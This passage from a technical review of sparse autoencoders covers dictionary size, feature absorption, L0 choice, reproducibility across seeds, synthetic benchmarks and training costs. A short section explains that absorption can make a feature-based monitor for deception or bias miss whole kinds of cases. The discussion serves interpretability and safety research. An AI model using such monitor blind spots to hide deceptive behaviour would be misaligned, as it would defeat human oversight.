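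The tests used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These produce one vector for a whole text, while each activation in a language model's residual stream belongs to a single token and must help predict the next token. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the residual stream, which they call a natural next step, so applying it to the SAEs of Claude or Gemma is an extrapolation.

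### What larger dictionaries add

Small language models provide more direct evidence. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask asked whether the extra features in a larger dictionary represent anything the smaller one had missed. They moved features from one SAE for GPT-2 into another and measured the change in reconstruction error.

For example, their SAE with 1,536 features has one that is active on "make sure". The closest features in their SAE with 768 features respond to "suggest" or "note", to "surely" or "no doubt", and to words about protection and security, and none has a similarity to it above about 0.35. When the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59 above its usual level, about twice as much as the larger SAE's, so the smaller SAE was evidently losing some of the information.

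Bussmann and Leask called a feature *novel* if its similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was 0.7 or less. Of the larger SAE's 1,536 features, 657 were novel. When they added the novel features to the smaller SAE one at a time, 628 reduced its error. Adding all 657 together reduced it by almost 10%. Of the other 879 features, 598 increased the error when added, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. The remaining 281 also reduced the error, so the cutoff is rough.

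The larger dictionary has twice as many features as the smaller one, an increase of 768, and 657 of its features are novel, so most of the increase seems to represent new information. This proportion might not hold at larger sizes, where the common concepts may already have features.

The follow-up paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), extends the method to larger dictionaries for GPT-2 and to two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. It also describes how the extra features can represent combinations of concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can give each colour and shape its own feature, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for every pairing, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, although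 it represents nothing new and no longer has the separate feature for "blue" that the smaller one had.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The direction for Albert Einstein became a sum that included directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. A language model given only the labels of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

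The more general concepts explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so "Einstein" is not just a combination of them. The remaining 45% may well include something specific to Einstein.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete list of basic concepts, and advise researchers to try several sizes for a given task. Peng and colleagues instead attribute combined features to dictionaries that are too small or that allow too few active features per activation, and they expect the combinations to separate once both limits are loose enough. The GPT-2 experiments cannot rule this out, because their dictionaries stopped at 98,304 features with about 44 active on each token, but the embedding experiments are not enough to confirm it for language models. Both groups agree that a small dictionary leaves concepts out.

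### Concepts with several dimensions

Some concepts may have more than one dimension, so they may not fit the frequency rule's assumption that one concept needs one feature. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a cycle, so each day corresponds to a position around a loop rather than a strength along a single direction. In a reply under their post, Bussmann and Leask report that the smallest dictionary has one weekday feature, while the dictionary with 49,152 features has features for individual days.

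To study how many features such a concept could use up, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added features, because each feature could cover a shorter arc and fewer had to be active at once. The improvement stopped only after dozens of features. On some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features.

Suppose a multi-dimensional concept occurs on 1 token in 100 and its loss falls as n^(−0.05) with n features, a rate close to what the researchers measured for spheres of six to eight dimensions. Suppose also that a simple concept occurs on 1 token in 10 million, and that one feature would remove its loss of 1. Adding another feature for the common concept would reduce the average loss per token by about 0.01 × 0.05 × n^(−1.05), while the rare concept's first feature would reduce it by 0.0000001. An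 autoencoder that minimises average loss would therefore give the common concept about 3,300 features before giving the rare one any.

In the general version, the frequency of the *n*th concept is proportional to n^(−(1+α)), and the loss on each concept falls as n^(−β) when it has n features. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to the dictionary. If β is smaller, it grows only as

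N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large represents only about five times as many concepts. Even one concept with several dimensions can greatly reduce the number of concepts represented. In a simulation where only the most common concept had several dimensions, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts.

But the worst cases used hollow spheres, meaning that the concept always had the same strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling at about two features per dimension, with the SAE using one for each end of each axis. A two-dimensional concept would then take about four features, which fit easily in a large dictionary.

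Real dictionaries show little sign of the worst case, in which thousands of features crowd around one concept. Those features should have very similar directions, but few features in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had a near-duplicate. When the researchers examined the closest pairs in one of these dictionaries, each feature's nearest neighbour was dead. Peng and colleagues also found small sets of features that together traced the curved arrangements of dates and colours in an embedding model.

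The question remains open for language models because nobody knows the true frequencies of their concepts or the shapes of the multi-dimensional ones. The theoretical model also makes simplifying assumptions, including that each feature represents only one concept, which absorption violates. On current evidence, rarity explains most missing features better than crowding by multi-dimensional concepts does.

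### Missing features and missing information

A concept without a feature of its own can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. When both are active, they indicate New York City, although Buffalo also fits both. A London borough without its own feature could be represented in the same way, through features for London districts, a part of the city and a local landmark.

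In other cases the SAE loses the information, as it did with "make sure". Reconstruction error helps to tell the two cases apart. If the error rises sharply whenever the concept occurs, and adding a feature from a larger dictionary reduces it, the smaller dictionary was missing something. If adding the feature makes the reconstruction worse, the existing features probably carried the information already. This test needs a larger dictionary that has the feature, so it can't be used for a concept that no available dictionary has isolated.

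Splitting a concept across several features makes no difference to reconstruction, but it makes the concept harder to find or change. No label in the dictionary would mention New York City, and a detector for it would have to check for the right combination of features. Switching off the two features would also disturb the model's representation of Chicago, which shares the first, and of Albany, which shares the second.

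## Concepts split, absorbed or mixed across features

A feature can have a plausible label for a concept and still be inactive on many examples of that concept. Its direction can also partly represent other concepts. Both faults can lower the training loss, so an SAE with a low loss may still have many of them.

*Splitting* is the least troublesome of these faults. A larger or sparser dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Someone who finds both features can combine them and lose little.

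*Absorption* is harder to notice. A general feature is inactive on some cases of its concept because more specific features activate instead, and the exceptions follow no pattern a reader could guess.

### How sparsity causes absorption

Suppose "starts with S" is a parent concept and the word "short" is its child. The parent occurs whenever the child does, and often without it. In this example, 25 of every 100 activations contain the parent, and 5 of those 25 also contain the child. Each concept has strength 1, and their directions, p and c, are perpendicular.

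An SAE can reconstruct all of these activations perfectly in two ways. It can give each concept its own feature, so that "short" activates both. Or it can give the second feature the combined direction p + c, scaled to length 1, and leave the first feature inactive on "short".

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active features on each of the 20 activations with the parent alone | 1 | 1 |
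| Active features on each of the 5 activations with both | 2 | 1 |
| Total active features | 30 | 25 |
| Sum of feature values | 30 | 27.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their values. It can also reduce a TopK SAE's error, because on "short" it frees one of the k places for another feature.

A linear encoder can easily produce the exception. If the first feature's encoder row is p − c, the feature's value is 1 on an ordinary S-word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so inspecting only that direction will not reveal the exception.

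Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE with four features on four artificial concepts with the frequencies used above. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept occurred only with the most common one, the SAE learned the absorbed version of that pair and still recovered the other two correctly. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

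Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the same word for nearly the opposite outcome, in which the parent keeps a feature and the children lose theirs. Suppose k children of one parent are present at once, and each child's direction is the parent's plus an individual part of length α. Separate child features leave no error and cost λk in penalty, where λ is now the price of each active feature. A single parent feature costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent feature alone is therefore cheaper when

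λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With two children present and α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1. With one child present there is no threshold, because both options use one feature, and only the child's feature leaves no error. When Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on artificial data of this kind, the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The two papers' results about "absorption" are therefore not interchangeable.

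Some designs counteract absorption by changing the training task. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first block has to reconstruct "short" on its own, so training favours keeping a general feature in that block active. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build parent and child links into the dictionary. They require a child feature to be active only when its parent is, and add a condition on how the two contribute to the reconstruction. They report that their SAEs learn many more parent and child pairs than earlier designs.

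### First letters in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues used a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, and collected the activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the whole activation. They then selected the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's direction.

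They did this for Google's public SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The chosen features classified first letters worse than the probes in every SAE. Features tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparsest SAEs, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many active features.

Feature 6510, in a layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, was one of the better features. It detected words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

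Feature 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But on "short", feature 1085 was about five times as active as feature 6510 usually is, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the reconstruction as feature 6510 usually does. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than switching off any other feature did. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information that feature 1085 had absorbed.

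The researchers then counted such cases automatically. A word counted as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all the main features for its letter were inactive, and one other feature, aligned with the probe, had a clearly larger effect on the answer than the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and a few they trained themselves on two other small models, with both L1 and TopK designs.

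The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the main feature is only weakly active. The method also does not work beyond layer 17, because by then the model has already moved information about the first letter from the word's position to the position where it writes the answer.

Absorption was more common in the larger dictionaries and in the sparser ones. In the Gemma dictionaries, increasing the size from 16,000 to 65,000 features made absorption worse. However, Peng and colleagues, working with embedding models, predict that general features return once a dictionary is large enough.

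### Why the label still looks right

The tokens that activate feature 6510 start with S, so "starts with S" is a fair description of them. The label is wrong only for tokens that start with S but don't activate the feature, and an explainer that is given only passages where the feature is active never gets those tokens.

The usual tests are also unlikely to reveal the errors. In fuzzing, the marked tokens from activating passages fit the label, and the randomly marked tokens from other passages will rarely include "short". The label is too broad, like "the name Tom" for a feature that requires "Hello Tom". Adding a condition could fix the Tom label, but an accurate label for feature 6510 would need a list of exceptions, which could differ in another SAE for the same model. Kim and colleagues' experts found this pattern in Gemma 2 9B, where a feature for words beginning with "sta" was inactive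 on "state".

To find the exceptions, a researcher has to collect examples of the concept and check whether the feature is active on each. This is easy when the concept is a word's first letter. For a concept such as deception, the researcher would need examples of many kinds, and might overlook a kind that has its own feature. A monitor based on the general feature would then miss every case of that kind. Chanin and colleagues single out monitoring for bias or deceptive behaviour as a use for which this matters.

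### Too few or too many active features

An SAE mixes correlated concepts, even ones that don't form a hierarchy, when the researcher sets the wrong number of active features.

Suppose concept B is present in 80% of the cases where concept A is, and the SAE can afford only one active feature. If that feature has the pure direction of A, the reconstruction misses B in 80% of the cases, with an average squared error of 0.8. If the feature also includes an amount t of B, the average error is

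0.8(1 − t)² + 0.2t²

This is smallest at t = 0.8, where it is 0.16, so training produces a feature that is nearly as much about B as about A.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on five artificial concepts, with an average of two present at a time. One concept tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, matching that average, recovered all five. They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the features for the other four concepts each acquired a component of the first. When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative. They give the example of a French poetry feature in a real model, which might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter concept.

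A larger test had 50 concepts, 11 of them present on average. With an L0 of 18, the SAE learned some mixtures but got many features right. With an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture.

At that low setting, the wrong dictionary also reconstructed better, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same number of active features. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. On such a plot, a method that found exactly the right features would look worse than one that mixed them.

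To choose L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly activations line up with decoder directions in general. The steps are:

1. Take a batch of b activations and subtract the decoder's constant from each.
2. Compute the component of every activation along every feature's direction.
3. Sort all these numbers from largest to smallest and read off the one at position n × b, with n well above any plausible L0.
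4. Repeat for SAEs trained with different L0 values and look for the lowest result.

The number at that position is close to zero if each feature stands for one concept, because most directions then barely overlap with a given activation. If features mix concepts, many directions overlap with it and the number is larger. In the 50-concept test, the score was lowest at the true value of 11.

The researchers trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 classification tasks that used only a few features at a time. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the highest target L0 in Google's Gemma 3 collection is 150, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

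The figure of 200 is less certain than that conclusion suggests. For one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat above 200, so the score gave a lower limit more than a best value. At an L0 of 750, some features seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, and the researchers suspect that no single L0 suits every feature. In the first-letter experiments, the features were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, but those SAEs had a different design, and first letters are only one kind of concept. A researcher studying a particular concept would do better to test several L0 values on it than to adopt 200.

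### Different runs, different features

If an SAE's features reflected only the language model, the random weights it starts training from should not affect them. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests this by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

The features of the two SAEs were paired one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In TopK SAEs with 32,768 features for one component of Pythia-160M, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

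More runs helped slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features scored lower on detection on average, but some had good labels, so they are not all noise. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to short strings inside longer, often non-English, words. A concept that seems to be missing from one SAE might therefore appear in another trained with a different seed.

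Overlap between SAEs fell as dictionaries grew and as the number of active features rose. It increased with longer training, but *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up activation space and should not be treated as a list of the features the model uses.

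Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They measured consistency as the average similarity between matched decoder directions. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, consistency reached 0.80. About 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and a language model rated the labels within such pairs an average of 8.3 out of 10 for closeness in meaning.

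This does not contradict the 42%, because an average similarity is a different quantity from a share of features above a threshold. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary, the residual stream and the training settings that gave the most consistent result. The two studies' results do differ on which design is more consistent, since Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU with L1.

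Similarity across runs also differed greatly between common and rare features. Features active more than about 27,000 times per million tokens had a mean similarity of 0.96, while those active at most 2.4 times per million had a mean of 0.51. A dictionary is most likely to lack features for rare concepts, and the features it does have for rare patterns are the least likely to reappear in another run.

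A theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle. If every activation is an exact sum of k features, and no two different combinations of k features give the same activation, then enough suitable data determine the dictionary completely, apart from the order and scale of its features. The theorem requires k × C(m, k)² examples for a dictionary of m features, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. That is 940,800 examples for 16 features and k = 3, and an astronomical number for a real dictionary. Real SAEs also do not reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem does not guarantee consistency for any SAE in use.

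Agreement between runs is an imperfect measure of whether an SAE has found the correct features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on data built from 80. The learned directions matched the true ones closely, at 0.95, but similarity between runs was only 0.77, because each run chose differently among several near-copies of the same true feature. Two runs could well agree on an incorrect solution too, since an SAE with too low an L0 learns a mixture of features instead of the correct ones.

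### Paying for consistency with computation

Two SAEs can have similar feature directions and still activate different features on the same token. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable feature values. On Pythia-160M, they found that matched directions in two TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the features active on a given token in either SAE were active in both.

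The encoder is one suspect. It computes every feature value in a single step, without comparing the features to see which combination explains the activation best. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, removed it. Their method, ConSDL, published in October 2026, finds the feature values for each activation by repeated calculation:

- Starting from zero, it improves the values over 30 steps so as to lower the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty.
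- It then keeps the features that are active and recalculates their values without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage that L1 causes.
- It holds these values fixed while it updates the directions, and it penalises features that are active together and point in nearly the same direction.

On Pythia-160M, without the recalculation or the penalty on similar directions, the consistency of directions was 0.29 and most features were dead. Adding only the recalculation raised consistency to 0.84, but thousands of features were near-duplicates. The complete method, which also includes the penalty, removed the duplicates and had a consistency of 0.81.

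Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two language models and two image models. Across seeds, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84, and its feature values had an average correlation of 0.78. These scores are 17.6% and 35.9% better than the average of the other designs, but only 1.9% and 13.3% better than the best other design on each measure. ConSDL's advantage is therefore mainly that the same features activate on the same inputs across seeds, since another design's directions were nearly as consistent.

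ConSDL needs much more computation than TopK. With a dictionary 16 times as wide as Pythia's activations, training took about 10 microseconds per token, against 1 for TopK. Computing feature values after training took 8.2 microseconds against 0.37, about 22 times as long, and users must repeat this step every time they apply the dictionary. The more consistent features did not make better classifiers. When a probe could use five features on Pythia, ConSDL scored 0.78 and TopK 0.80. The extra computation is easiest to justify when other researchers need to reproduce a finding about particular features. All four models tested are small, so it is unknown whether the gains hold for models with billions of parameters.

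### Tests where the true features are known

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes the artificial benchmark on which Korznikov's and Vafaii's groups tested their SAEs. The benchmark resembles real activations more closely than the small examples above. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. The most common occur in 40% of samples and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child can occur only with its parent and two children of the same parent never occur together. Other features are correlated more loosely. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, so it has to leave out most of the true ones, as SAEs for language models presumably do.

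The researchers matched each SAE feature to the closest true feature and measured how well it detected that feature. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common true features, so the information was available to a linear classifier. The SAE average leaves out the thousands of true features for which the SAE had no room.

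Reconstruction was again a poor guide to feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed relatively badly, while Matching Pursuit reconstructed best but had poor features. As the researchers squeezed the same true features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved further, even though it recovered those features less well. It seems to have benefited from accidental overlaps between directions. Vafaii and colleagues found that Matching Pursuit detected rare features well on this benchmark, but they used a dictionary large enough for every true feature. A more thorough search for feature values may help mainly when the dictionary contains the right features.

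*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, September 2026) reports a much bleaker result. It followed a published protocol for showing when SAEs recover parent and child features and when they merge them. The data had 256 true features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average. The study trained 200 SAEs under ten combinations of sparsity penalty, dictionary size and share of features in parent and child pairs.

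None of the 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features, and none merged a pair. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, yet a typical true feature's closest match had a similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7. Of 51,200 possible matches, 215 (0.42%) reached the required similarity of 0.95. Doubling the training time for one combination of settings changed almost nothing. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs with a faster and more usual procedure, covering all 165 combinations in the protocol. Again, none recovered every feature or merged a pair, though a third of these SAEs had only 128 features and so could not have recovered all 256.

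The sparsity figures suggest that the SAEs failed mainly because too many of their features were active at once. Full recovery of 256 features at a similarity of 0.95 is a strict standard, but the low number of individual matches shows that strictness is not the main reason. In the SAEs with 256 features, roughly 75 to 120 were active at once, although the data contained at most eight on average. That is more active features than the space has dimensions, so an SAE can combine them to reconstruct an activation without having any of the right directions. A TopK SAE limited to eight active features could not have done this, but all the SAEs used plain ReLU with an L1 penalty, and Plascencia leaves other designs such as TopK to later work.

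The result also differs from absorption. It changed little whether none or all of the true features belonged to parent and child pairs. Absorption requires features that roughly correspond to concepts, and here they mostly did not.

### From artificial data to real models

An SAE may fail on a language model because the model's activations are not sums of a few fixed directions. Artificial activations are built as such sums, so an SAE that fails on them must do so because of its design, size or training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark of artificial activations as a minimum standard, and argue that a design that fails it is unlikely to work on a real model.

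That argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations, and nobody knows whether that is true. Choi and colleagues show that the same SAE design can succeed or fail depending on the number of true features in the data. They varied only that number, keeping 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, all equally common. With about 3,000 true features, both ReLU and TopK SAEs recovered the directions with an average similarity of 0.98. With about 12,000, the average was 0.37 for ReLU and 0.18 for TopK.

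Tests also differ in how crowded the space is. Korznikov and colleagues used the most crowded space and found that three of four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features.

| Data | True features | Dimensions | Dimensions per active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 5 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 8 to 16 |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 to 12,288 | 768 | 13 |
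| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 768 | 23 |

For Korznikov and colleagues' main SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the last figure was 14, but the researchers chose that sparsity, so it is weak evidence of how many concepts Gemma represents at once. A recovery rate from any of these tests is therefore not an estimate for a language model. A failure is stronger evidence when it persists across many settings, including easy ones. By that standard, the imperfect detection in *SynthSAEBench* is stronger evidence than the 200 failed runs, because it occurred in the least crowded data and with every design tested.

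Success on artificial data is weaker evidence that a method will work on real models. Nelson and colleagues tried an encoder that refines its feature values over five steps. On artificial data with independent features, the features activated by two runs overlapped by 99.7%. On Pythia-160M the overlap was 37.5%, slightly below that of the ordinary TopK SAE, although the new encoder reconstructed activations better. ConSDL kept more of its advantage, but it too did less well on real activations, with a consistency of 0.84 after near-perfect recovery on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real models may have more concepts than the artificial data, concepts with more uneven frequencies, or activations that are not sums of fixed directions. The first two would call for larger dictionaries and better training, while the third would limit any method of this type.

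## What training costs in compute, data and storage

Covering more concepts requires larger dictionaries, which take more resources to train. An SAE project needs resources to run the language model to produce activations, store them, train the SAE on them, and label the features. Projects seldom train only one SAE, so most of these requirements multiply with the number of layers and settings.

### One SAE for Llama 3.1 8B

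Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with 131,072 features on 1.28 billion activations from layer 15, about halfway through the model.

The encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 1.07 billion together. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to compute the gradients:

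6 × 1.07 billion × 1.28 billion ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The language model needs only two operations per weight, because nobody is training it, and only its first half has to run. That half has about 3.5 billion weights:

2 × 3.5 billion × 1.28 billion ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ operations

At 16 bits per number, one activation takes 8,192 bytes, so all of them take about 10.5 terabytes.

These rough figures leave out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which increase with the length of the text. They also assume that every SAE weight is used for every token, although software can save work by skipping inactive features. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, would finish both computations in about 12 hours.

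How the computation divides between running the language model and training the SAE depends on the size of the dictionary. With 16,384 features, training the SAE would take an eighth as much computation, and running the language model would account for about 90% of the total. With a million features, training the SAE would account for almost 90%.

### Layers, settings and trial runs

The table compares this SAE with a set of 96 SAEs that covers all 32 layers at three levels of sparsity. The labelling costs use the prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated for Llama 3.1 70B.

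| Part of the bill | One SAE | 96 SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Running the language model | 9 × 10¹⁸ operations | 2 × 10¹⁹ operations |
| Storing activations | 10.5 terabytes | 336 terabytes |
| Training | 8 × 10¹⁸ operations | 8 × 10²⁰ operations |
| Writing labels | $26 | $2,500 |
| Testing labels by detection | $770 | $74,000 |

The figure in the first row only doubles, because one run through the whole model produces the activations for every layer. SAEs that differ only in sparsity can share stored activations, but each needs its own training run and labels.

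Reported training times for SAEs vary with the amount of text and the size of the model. In *Aligned Training* (2026), one run on 50 million tokens took about 13 minutes on an H100. Wang and colleagues used two GPUs and about 500 million tokens per SAE. They trained 30 SAEs for each model, which took 17 hours in total for Gemma 2 2B and 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B.

Trial runs can take far more compute than the final one. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports about three hours on one H200 GPU for a typical single-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. All the runs and searches over settings for one layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 hours. For one set of classification tests used in evaluation, collecting the activations took about another 75 GPU-hours, and training the classifiers took several thousand CPU-hours.

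Running a trained SAE takes little compute and memory. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports running Gemma 2 9B and the encoder of a 131,000-feature SAE together on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The encoder took up about 0.9 gigabytes. This is why public collections of trained SAEs matter so much to researchers outside large companies.

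### The price of labels

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) calculates that writing a label costs about $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o mini and $0.003 with GPT-4o, varying slightly with the label's format. At those rates, labelling 131,072 features would cost less than $30 with the smaller model and about $370 to $460 with the larger one.

Testing the labels costs more than writing them, because the scorer has to read many passages for each feature. Detection with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $7,200 for this dictionary at the prices Paulo and colleagues used, and simulating every token separately would cost about $287,000. Their cheapest test, which uses a small embedding model to compare labels with passages, would cost about $66, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.32 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

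More specialised scorers may lower the cost. Chen tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. For the same number of passages, Chen estimated that detection with Jev would cost a tenth as much as with Llama 3.1 70B, or about $76 for this dictionary. The two models were about equally accurate on the same set of fuzzing tests.

Agents that revise their labels vary widely in price. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) makes 13 calls to GPT-4o mini for each feature. This costs $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a label written in one call. Labelling the whole dictionary this way would cost about $790. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid $0.39 to $1.70 per feature for their agent, and at that price the whole dictionary would cost between $51,000 and $223,000.

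### How compute grows with the dictionary

If the number of dimensions stays the same, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to

number of features × number of training steps

Templeton and colleagues varied the number of features and the number of training steps to find the best combination for a given amount of compute when training sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best combination, the loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and steps also grew as power laws with compute, with the number of features growing somewhat faster. The researchers used these trends to choose the number of steps for their 34-million-feature dictionary.

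That split gives the lowest loss, but not necessarily the best coverage. If covering rarer concepts takes proportionally more text as well as more features, compute grows with the square of the dictionary's size, so a dictionary ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They wrote that finding them in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had. This was a judgement, since they had no estimate of the total number of features.

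The judgement seems reasonable given the Llama example. If the researcher wanted a billion features for layer 15, enough for concepts that occur about once in a billion tokens, training would take about 5 × 10²⁶ operations at the same number of tokens per feature as before. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. The SAE for one layer would therefore need more than 600 times as much compute as the model.

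Skipping inactive features would considerably reduce the SAE's share of the compute. Templeton and colleagues called for much more efficient algorithms. They suggested that an SAE could use only part of its dictionary on each token, as in a mixture-of-experts model, or learn rare features from fewer examples.

### Google's public collections

The largest published SAE training effort is Google's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). It covers three places within every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total, and the full set has more than 2,000 SAEs, including versions with different sparsity. Each SAE was trained on between 4 billion and 16 billion tokens.

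Training Gemma Scope took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of stored activations. Google DeepMind's announcement of the collection, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives the compute as about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The two figures are compatible if Gemma 2 9B took about a third more compute to train than GPT-3.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations at 32 bits per number, twice as many as in the Llama example. Eight billion activations from one place in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took about 100 tebibytes. By their calculations, keeping the activations for 10 to 100 days still typically cost at most a tenth as much as producing them again once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs with new settings at any time. They note that producing activations as needed is better when disk space is limited or the researchers know all the settings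 in advance.

Reading the stored data quickly enough was also a problem. An SAE has only two layers, so each training step is short. Training one SAE for Gemma 2 9B required more than a gibibyte of activations per second to keep the processors busy. The team set up servers that read the data once and passed it to several training runs.

For the December 2025 successor, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before, and trained over a trillion parameters. They trained 12 SAEs for each layer of five Gemma 3 models, one for each combination of three places in the layer, two sizes and two sparsity targets. They then finetuned a second version of each SAE for the chat models.

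McDougall and colleagues also trained models that reconstruct several layers at once. A feature from one layer can help reconstruct every later layer, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute would grow that way too, but software that skips inactive features kept its growth roughly linear. They also saved training time by starting these models from single-layer models that were already trained.

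### Repeating activations instead of storing new ones

Storage depends on how many different activations the SAE needs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, November 2026) separates this number from the length of training. An SAE can train once on 1.28 billion different activations, or eight times on the same 160 million. The training steps take the same compute either way, but the second option needs an eighth of the storage.

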